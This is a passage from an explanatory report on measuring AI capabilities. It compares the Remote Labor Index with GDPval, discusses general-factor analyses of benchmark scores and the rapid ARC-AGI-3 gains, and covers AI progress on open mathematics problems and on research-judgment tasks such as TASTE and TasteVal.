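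Some of the rise in RLI scores since launch must come from changes in how the researchers ran the test. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticized each piece of work, and the agent doing the project revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. These changes can't explain most of Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5, since both models had the new setup. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run.

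### Longer projects and missing context

RLI projects take people an average of 29 hours, compared with about 7 for GDPval tasks. On a METR-style curve with a slope of 2, that difference in length would reduce the odds of success by a factor of about 3.4. The odds at launch differed by a factor of 35, so a roughly tenfold gap would remain after accounting for length.

Project length probably explains less of the gap between GDPval and RLI scores than the GDPval results suggest. Win rates on GDPval fall steadily as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI stays flat or rises slightly with the time a project takes a person. A skilled musician can transcribe some music quickly, but the models still can't, while they finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours. The pattern is rough because the three newest models succeeded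 on only about 15, 20 and 38 projects, but it gives no reason to think that shorter projects would have produced much higher scores.

Missing context lowers AI's performance. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what they had left out. But according to Brand and Burnham, GDPval and RLI both supply all the necessary information and little else, which makes their tasks tidier than most office work.

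Neither test lets the AI consult a client, and Mazeika and colleagues told the agents not to ask questions. The freelancers could presumably talk to their clients, so some of the human work may reflect preferences that weren't in the brief. This could put AI at a disadvantage on RLI, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Spreadsheets compared with 3D models

The type of output is a more convincing explanation. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and produce text or office files. RLI projects mostly produce visual or audio work, such as an animation, a building design or a piece of music.

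Early agents often failed at these projects in obvious ways. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI's work, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupted files in 18%, and some work had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next.

By July the failures were often less obvious. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were still unprofessional. For an apartment project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

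Visual work caused trouble on GDPval too. Black squares spoiled more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced. Patwardhan and colleagues then told the model to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points in a version of the test that also gave it a choice of four attempts. So some failures came from not checking the work, not from being unable to do it. The critic agent in the newer RLI setup addresses the same weakness.

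These failures reflect uneven ability, because an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one would fail under any reasonable standard. The few RLI projects that AI completed at launch also fit this explanation. Some, such as written reports and code for interactive charts, resemble GDPval tasks. Others involved making logos and sound effects or separating a singer's voice from the music, so AI could do some visual and audio work. It did worse when it had to operate specialized software or keep many parts consistent.

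### How the passing standard changes the gap

GDPval graders judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as an expert's, while RLI evaluators judge whether a client would accept it. RLI's standard seems easier to meet, since a client could accept work that is worse than an expert's.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by having more experts review work on which GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. They reversed the original verdict on another 23%, preferring GPT-5's work, and rated most of the rest "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, so about 18% of all its work was unfit for use. If every usable piece passed, its score would be roughly 82%, more than twice its official 39%.

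If GDPval used a client standard, its scores would therefore probably be higher and the gap with RLI wider, so the difference in wording can't be the reason RLI scores are so low. But in practice the standards also differ in how they treat flaws. A GDPval grader can prefer AI work that contains a mistake if the expert's version is worse overall, while a single serious flaw is enough to fail an RLI project.

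All-or-nothing grading can make an AI's ability look much more uneven than partial credit does. Suppose reports and animations each have ten parts, and an AI has a 95% chance of getting each report part right and a 70% chance for each animation part. With credit for each part, its average scores are 95% and 70%. If one wrong part ruins the whole, and mistakes are independent, the AI succeeds on about 60% of reports (0.95¹⁰) and 3% of animations (0.7¹⁰). Its ability is the same in both cases, but it looks nearly useless at animation under all-or-nothing grading.

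Epoch AI's tests of its own work show a similar effect. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% under a detailed marking scheme. A month later, their successors still fell short of Epoch's employee standard in Hong's test. Someone who saw only the first result might think AI was most of the way to doing the job, while someone who saw only the second might think it had barely started.

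A pass mark can also hide progress. At RLI's launch, evaluators compared different models' work directly and generally ranked newer models above older ones, even though almost all of the work failed. If this continues, scores can stay low for a long time and then jump when many projects reach the pass mark at around the same time. That jump would look like a crashing wave even if quality had been rising steadily.

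Scores also depend on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, for which it gave about the same overall score as human evaluators. But it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times what human evaluators gave it. Human judges are not perfectly reliable either. GDPval graders agree with one another 71% of the time. RLI evaluators agree 94% of the time, but two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Two of the RLI researchers provided better evidence of reliability when they checked 50 projects and found no case in which evaluators had wrongly failed the AI.

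### Which jobs and projects the tests include

The choice of projects also widened the gap. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects, and they wanted a test that would track future progress. If writing had made up a fifth of RLI and AI had completed half of those projects, the best launch score would have been 12% instead of 2.5% with the same AI systems.

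RLI also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes most legal work for privacy reasons, along with teamwork and projects that require talking to clients. GDPval leaves out work that depends on private data, specialized company software or communication with other people. Both omit important parts of many jobs, so a high score on either test would not mean that AI can replace the people who do them.

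When GDPval launched, the strongest models came close to matching experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model had low win rates in some other sectors. Win rates also varied between individual occupations. GPT-5 did best on plain text, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. These differences are further evidence of level unevenness. The passing standard is unlikely to explain them, because graders in every occupation made the same kind of comparison, but stricter graders or stronger human experts in some occupations could still account for part of the variation.

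RLI has too few successes for a reliable ranking of project types. Manus's 2.5% amounted to six projects, and even Fable 5 averaged fewer than two successes per category. The published scores also don't show whether the weakest categories have improved faster than the strongest, because OpenAI's April announcement gives one overall GDPval figure per model and the July RLI results are also overall scores.

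Other tests suggest fast progress on work that RLI agents found hard. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 67.5% for Fable 5. The model also scored 0.84 out of 1 on a test of reading sheet music for string quartets, up from 0.19 for OpenAI's previous model. Reading sheet music is easier to check than arranging a song from a recording, which is one of RLI's public projects, and a model that does well on BenchCAD may not design a ring that a jeweler would sell. Still, RLI's July scores are probably out of date for the kinds of work where AI was weakest.

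## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability

GPT-5.5 scored far lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, but it outscored GPT-5 on both. Benchmarks differ a lot in difficulty, but a model that outscores another on one benchmark usually does so on others. Statisticians summarize this pattern with a *general factor*, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks.

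A general factor in benchmark scores might mean that AI has one underlying ability that improves performance on every task as it grows. But scores can also rise together without a shared ability.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

A benchmark can compare models only while it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this limit by linking 41 benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI's data on four models and three mathematics tests show how the linking works.

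| Model | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | – | – | 98 |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 1% | – | 126 |
| o3-mini | – | 77% | 11% | 140 |
| GPT-5 | – | 87% | 25% | 150 |

GSM8K consists of school word problems, the mock AIME imitates a US math contest, and FrontierMath is much harder than either. Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here. But GPT-4 did far better than Llama 2-7B on GSM8K, o3-mini did far better than GPT-4 on the mock AIME, and GPT-5 beat o3-mini on both the mock AIME and FrontierMath. With enough shared tests like these, Epoch can place all four models on one scale.

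Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The curve has the same S shape as the success-duration curve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

A benchmark's slope determines how fast scores change as models improve, so the same steady progress can look sudden on one benchmark and gradual on another. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

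Epoch set the index's scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Lewis points out that the apparent size of each gain depends on the S-shaped curve, and that the index assumes this curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Benchmark designers also aim for tests that separate current models, so a change in how fast the index rises could partly reflect a change in the tests.

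The index is also poorly suited to detecting unevenness. The formula assigns each benchmark its own difficulty, so if AI is far worse at one kind of work than another, it rates the benchmarks in the weak area as harder. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics and software, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns that they can't show whether one field has advanced faster over the long run, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

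### One large component and a small one

Principal component analysis (PCA) can show how much information is lost when many scores are reduced to one. For example, a teacher with pupils' marks in twelve subjects might want a single number per pupil that preserves as much as possible of the differences between them. PCA finds this number by giving each subject a weight and adding up the weighted marks. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. If pupils who do well in one subject do well in all of them, the first sum captures nearly all the differences between pupils.

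Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models' scores across benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variation in scores. All its weights were positive, and those on the main benchmarks were similar in size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond's science questions to 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems, so the component is roughly an average across benchmarks. Epoch filled in many missing scores using the most similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

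The second component was barely larger than PCA would find in random data. It had positive weights on tests of AI agents and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. This pattern puzzled the Epoch researcher who ran the analysis until a colleague recognized it as Claude's. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

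Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models' order on a coding test therefore predicts their order on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts their order on another coding test.

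### Shared ability or separate investments

Epoch offers two readings of these results. In the "deep" reading, one underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. Early language models fit this reading, because training on ordinary web text let them beat systems built for particular language tasks.

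In the "contingent" reading, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all these abilities at once. AlphaGo fits this reading because it was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else.

If the deep reading is right, AI should get better even at tasks that no developer is trying to improve it on. If the contingent reading is right, AI will fall behind on those tasks, and it will improve broadly only for as long as developers can afford to work on everything.

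Benchmark scores look much the same whether or not they reflect one general ability. The invented scores below are for two unrelated skills, translating Greek and reading circuit diagrams.

| Model | Greek (one model a year) | Circuits (one model a year) | Greek (all released together) | Circuits (all released together) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| B | 35% | 20% | 75% | 55% |
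| C | 50% | 30% | 80% | 45% |
| D | 65% | 40% | 85% | 55% |
| E | 80% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

When the developer releases one model a year, scores on the two skills have a correlation of exactly 1, and PCA finds a single component that explains all the variation. This could happen even if the developer used separate teams and separate data for each skill, because both scores rose only as time passed and the work continued. Among the five models released together, the correlation is exactly 0.

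Epoch warns that including models released years apart pushes up correlations between benchmarks, because those models will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models released from 2019 to 2025.

### Comparing models of the same age

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models' scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, coding and science. To remove the effect of time, he fitted a straight line of score against release date for each benchmark. Models that beat the trend on one benchmark usually beat it on the others. Removing the effect of time lowered the average correlation between benchmarks only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%.

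These shares are much larger than Epoch's "about half" partly because Krakauer used fewer benchmarks, which by itself raises the figure. Even with five completely unrelated tests, the first component would account for at least a fifth of the variation.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger analysis of twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, which counted the same model at different reasoning settings separately. Adjusting for release date cut the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop could be due to chance, since its uncertainty interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When each model was counted only once, the drop was 24 points. Even after the adjustment, only one factor was worth keeping by a standard test.

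Zhu also predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or agent-style work, including GDPval, using the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in scores and a three-factor version explained 81%, which suggests that a single number loses some information, but not much. The extra factors helped under the prediction methods that worked best but not under two others.

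Time explains part of the general factor, but much of the factor seems to remain after accounting for time. This rules out the extreme version of the contingent reading, in which models of the same age would look like the five released together in the example. It doesn't establish the deep reading, though, because models released on the same day still differ in size and budget, and a richer company can pay to improve mathematics, coding and other skills all at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models in which the largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Bigger models may do better at everything because size improves one shared ability, or because it leaves room for many separate ones.

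Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent reading, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the strength in software had lasted, while the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics index was within a point of the general index. Anthropic may have put more work into mathematics, or general progress may have improved it. Training a model on one skill and testing it on others would better distinguish the two readings.

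### Whether the general factor is breaking up

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already peaked. On four of his benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. He takes this decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialized.

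Four models are far too few to show that the general factor is declining steeply, as Krakauer acknowledges. The leading models had also come close to the maximum score on some of the tests, so the remaining differences between them on those tests were mostly noise. Zhu's data, from July 2026, include many reasoning models, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variation across twelve benchmarks. That is hard to reconcile with a steep decline, although the two studies used different models and tests.

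Krakauer's other evidence for hidden specialization is that most correlations turned negative once he removed the first component, with an average of −0.24. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because removing the component is roughly like subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its average on some tests has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation would be about −0.25 for any set of models. But the arithmetic doesn't determine which tests pair up. Competition mathematics paired with science questions, and school mathematics paired with coding, so there may be real groups of skills beneath the general factor.

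### Profiles measured against people

A general factor describes differences between models, not how one model's abilities compare with a person's. In the example with one model a year, a single ability fits the scores perfectly, but model E still gets 80% on Greek and 50% on circuits. If a skilled person would get 90% on both, model E is 10 points behind on Greek and 40 points behind on circuits, which correlations between the models' scores cannot show.

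When researchers added people to the index as test-takers in 2026, no single score could rank people and many of the models correctly on both abstract visual puzzles and graduate science questions. Most people solve the puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on the science questions, while many models do the opposite.

The researchers therefore estimated four abilities for each test-taker, covering abstract puzzles, science, agent work and older question-answering tests. They estimated in August 2026 that the best models had overtaken every group of people on science, including committees of experts, but still trailed experts on abstract puzzles. These estimates are shaky because only 6% of the possible scores existed, so the researchers had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of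 their ten runs placed the human groups differently.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from a well-established theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system gets full marks for matching a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
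| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In these scores, both the levels of ability and the rates of improvement look very uneven. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as the memory of a person it met yesterday. Reasoning gained seven points in about two and a half years, while three of the ten abilities did not improve. A single index score for each model would show only that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.

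This profile depends partly on how Hendrycks and colleagues scored the models. GPT-4 scored zero for hearing because it could not process audio, so GPT-5's six points reflect a new kind of input more than a gradual gain in skill. The scores also stop at the level of an educated adult, which makes the profile look more even than it would on an open-ended scale. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to give every ability ten points, though someone who uses a model to write reports may not care whether it can keep a musical beat.

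The profile is also out of date. In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving people and AI systems the same unpublished tests of ten faculties. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats in a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. This would put every faculty on the same human scale, but it could not distinguish between systems that beat everyone in the sample.

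Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for imaginary systems. They say existing tests leave large gaps in several areas, including learning, attention and social cognition, so some of the faculties where AI might be weakest have the fewest good tests.

### A low point that rose in months

Epoch suggested that a benchmark unlike anything in models' training would help show whether their ability is general. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that people find easier than AI does, launched it in March 2026 as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. People could solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1%.

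Scores for OpenAI's models then rose very quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
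| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Part of the original gap came from the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of a game grew too long, the setup also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older material instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

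The scores also made models look further behind people than they were. They measure efficiency by comparing the number of actions a player takes to finish each level with the median among people who completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, so a score of 38.3% is not far below an average person's, even though people can solve every game.

But the adapted setup can't explain most of the later rise, because GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra wrote down each game's rules and its own plans in shorthand. With the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

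The jump was hard to predict from other benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, and GPT-6 scored 95%. Someone who saw only those two scores would have expected the models to be about equally good at the new games.

This could still fit a single general ability if ARC-AGI-3 has a very steep slope. The odds of success on the standard setup rose about 20-fold between July and September. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, that rise would require a gain of about 14 points on Epoch AI's index. The record score on that index had risen by only about 12 points in the ten months to June 2026. So either ARC-AGI-3 is much steeper than the original, or GPT-6 had improved at something these games depend on more than most benchmarks do. A targeted improvement is plausible because OpenAI had studied its models'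 failures on the games in detail by July.

ARC-AGI-3 shows that a large gap can close within six months, but this case may not be typical. Developers had an incentive to work on a well-known public test, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much ordinary work. Other weaknesses have lasted longer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that AI still struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. That report predates GPT-6, so this gap may have narrowed too.

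The gap on ARC-AGI-3 has also closed for only some models. In October 2026, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. A month later, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 and also under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. People who use smaller models may keep running into a weakness for some time after the best models no longer have it.

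## Checkable work and judgment in mathematics and AI research

Mathematics has seen a jump as sudden as the one on ARC-AGI-3, on problems people had worked on for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, it counts 32 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025.

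The most famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The long-open question of whether these equations can break down and give infinite speeds is one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution from one of its internal models. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026).

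Live Science also reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Choosing a method and carrying it out are different skills, so if Buckmaster is right, people supplied some of the judgment and the agents did the rest.

### Whether mathematics is a crashing wave

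Progress on famous open problems doesn't yet meet the definition of a crashing wave, which requires AI to solve most of them. Of the 100 problems on djbinder's list, 68 are still open. But the other 32 were solved in six months, which is 16 times the pace of the best earlier year.

A count of solved problems can rise suddenly even if ability grows steadily, because unfinished proofs aren't counted. Suppose the odds of AI solving a typical famous problem start at 1 in 10,000 and grow tenfold every four months. Out of 100 such problems, AI would on average solve 0.01 at the start, 0.1 after four months, 1 after eight, 9 after a year and 50 after sixteen months. Almost all of the increase would come in the last eight months, although the log-odds would have risen by the same amount in every four-month period.

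The count also leaves out failures. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens (pieces of text) the model needed to find them would cost about $2,000. That is cheap for ten research results, but OpenAI had also tried problems its model could not solve. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that month that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. At those rates, ten successes would mean 200 to 1,000 attempts.

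The same comment includes the million-dollar prize problems among the failures. OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, within weeks, so a failure in August was a poor guide to what AI could do in September.

How capable AI looks also depends on which problems people count. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems that Epoch grades by significance with help from mathematicians. By August, AI had solved 3 of the 50, mostly less interesting ones. Djbinder's list has the opposite bias, because famous problems attract the most effort from AI companies.

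Problems can also change status without anyone finding a new proof. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier. Such cases probably explain little of djbinder's total, since mathematicians are unlikely to overlook a solution to one of their most-discussed problems.

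Within mathematics, the advance looks fairly broad. Djbinder found no support for the theory that, because a computer can search through many cases, AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples (single cases that prove a conjecture false). Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Across fields, the advance looks much less even. Mathematics, which Mowshowitz recalls was once strangely hard for language models, went from one of their weak subjects to one of their strongest in a few years. Programming has also improved quickly, and Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in those two subjects. Both contain many *checkable tasks*, whose results someone can verify quickly and reliably, for example by running tests or a proof checker. Rapid progress therefore seems to extend across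 checkable work rather than being confined to mathematics.

### Designing tests and judging ideas

AI research is a useful place to look for the limits of that wave because it combines checkable work, such as making a program run faster, with decisions that nobody can verify quickly, such as which research project deserves the next six months.

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. METR also added tasks that depend on judgment, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model from autumn 2026, as "borderline above the bar" on this task and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar".

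Both verdicts can be true if the bar is lower than the standard for actual use. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reads them as a sign of promise in work that is not yet usable. Usefulness to METR is also a demanding standard, because METR has designed evaluations for years and even a competent design may add nothing to what it already has. As on the Remote Labor Index, AI work can improve for a year without changing the results if none of it reaches the pass mark.

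In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophers often disagree about how good an argument is, so how much this result shows depends on what counts as a correct score. METR has only a few judgment tasks of either kind, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) dealt with disagreement more directly in *TASTE*. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety research, then had experienced researchers score each one from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred proposal.

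Human researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

However, the test measures agreement with researchers, who could share a mistaken view about which projects will pay off. A model that avoided their mistake would score lower for it. Keeping only the pairs on which people felt confident probably also widened the gap. If the test had included pairs that divide the researchers, human agreement would have been closer to 50% and the gap would have been smaller.

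### Choosing experiments

A test with a similar name gave the opposite result. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them, which separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. They also recruited 24 experts and compared the model with the best expert attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, so it needed about 43% as much to get equally far.

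They report that models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if the trend was smooth, models first matched the best expert attempts three or four months before Opus 5.5.

Choosing experiments is surely a kind of judgment, so these results don't show that AI is good at checkable tasks and bad at judgment. TasteVal and TASTE seem to differ in how soon a choice is tested. In TasteVal, an experiment produces a result that can guide the next choice. In TASTE, nobody carries out the proposals, so a model has to predict what experienced people will think of them. METR's evaluation design task is similar to TASTE, because METR staff decide whether a design is useful.

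TasteVal has limits as a comparison with people. Recruited experts don't know a task as well as someone who has worked on it for a year, and that kind of familiarity made people many times faster in METR's code. TasteVal also measures computing power instead of time or money. A result based on eight tasks may not hold for research in general, especially for projects whose value becomes clear only after years.

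### AI's record inside OpenAI and Google

Laboratories' own records cover the work that tests leave out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the results vary widely by task.

| Work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Checking training runs | 79% |
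| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% |
| Complex inference coding | 25% |

The odds of success are about 11 times higher for checking a training run than for complex inference coding (writing the software that runs a finished model), although both are technical work at the same company.

Task length could account for much of that difference. On a success-duration curve with a slope of 2, the odds of success fall by a factor of 11 when a task is about 16 times longer. If a typical check takes a person 15 minutes and a typical piece of complex inference coding takes four hours, length alone would explain the gap. If both take about the same time, the gap is strong evidence of level unevenness within a single workplace.

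Agents are useful despite these failures. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. In August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. That figure measures how much work agents do, including on failed attempts, rather than how much research gets done.

People still make the main decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Use of the agents grew across these phases between January and August, but they rarely did high-level planning. This fits the results from METR and from Baig and colleagues, though it could also mean that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

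Google DeepMind reports even more human involvement. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure includes any change a person worked on, whether for a minute or a day, so it doesn't measure how much of the work people did.

In October, DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed an above-trend result to extra computing power and investment. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The October figures are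 better evidence than a remark in an interview, but they may already be out of date.

### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam uses this internal data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong. He got his 133-fold gap for September by comparing OpenAI's work with an estimate for the best models available anywhere. He also makes a fairer comparison, using an estimated benchmark horizon for the models each company's staff were using. The horizons here are for an 80% success rate, and the figures for internal work come from Faisal.

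| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon on internal work | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Benchmark-based horizon compared with internal work | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
| Implied benchmark-based horizon | About 9 hours | About 6 hours |
| Horizon in *AI 2027* compared with internal work | 111 times longer | 114 times longer |

*AI 2027* is a widely read scenario in which AI soon automates AI research.

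The size of the gap between OpenAI's and METR's results depends on the success rate. If a typical task in OpenAI's two-to-four-hour group takes 2.8 hours, a success rate of 46% suggests that agents succeed half the time on tasks of about 2.4 hours. METR's figure for the same success rate is 27 hours, about 11 times as long. At an 80% success rate, METR's slope implies a horizon of about five and a half hours, roughly 20 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. These are rough comparisons across different models and dates, but they suggest that agents at OpenAI fail more often on short requests than METR's curve predicts.

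One of the three objections Naam answers is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he converts into time horizons, may not be the ideal measure. This objection has some merit, but using METR's direct measurement from November instead still leaves a gap of 20-fold or more.

Another objection is that some of the requests were impossible for anyone. Even a small share of impossible requests would shorten the 80% horizon a lot. If one request in ten is impossible at every length, agents must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 2, this cuts the horizon by more than half. If one in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%. A person would fail at the impossible requests too, so part of the gap may come from the requests rather than the AI.

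The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam replies that Anthropic has not published comparably detailed data, and criticizes it for this.

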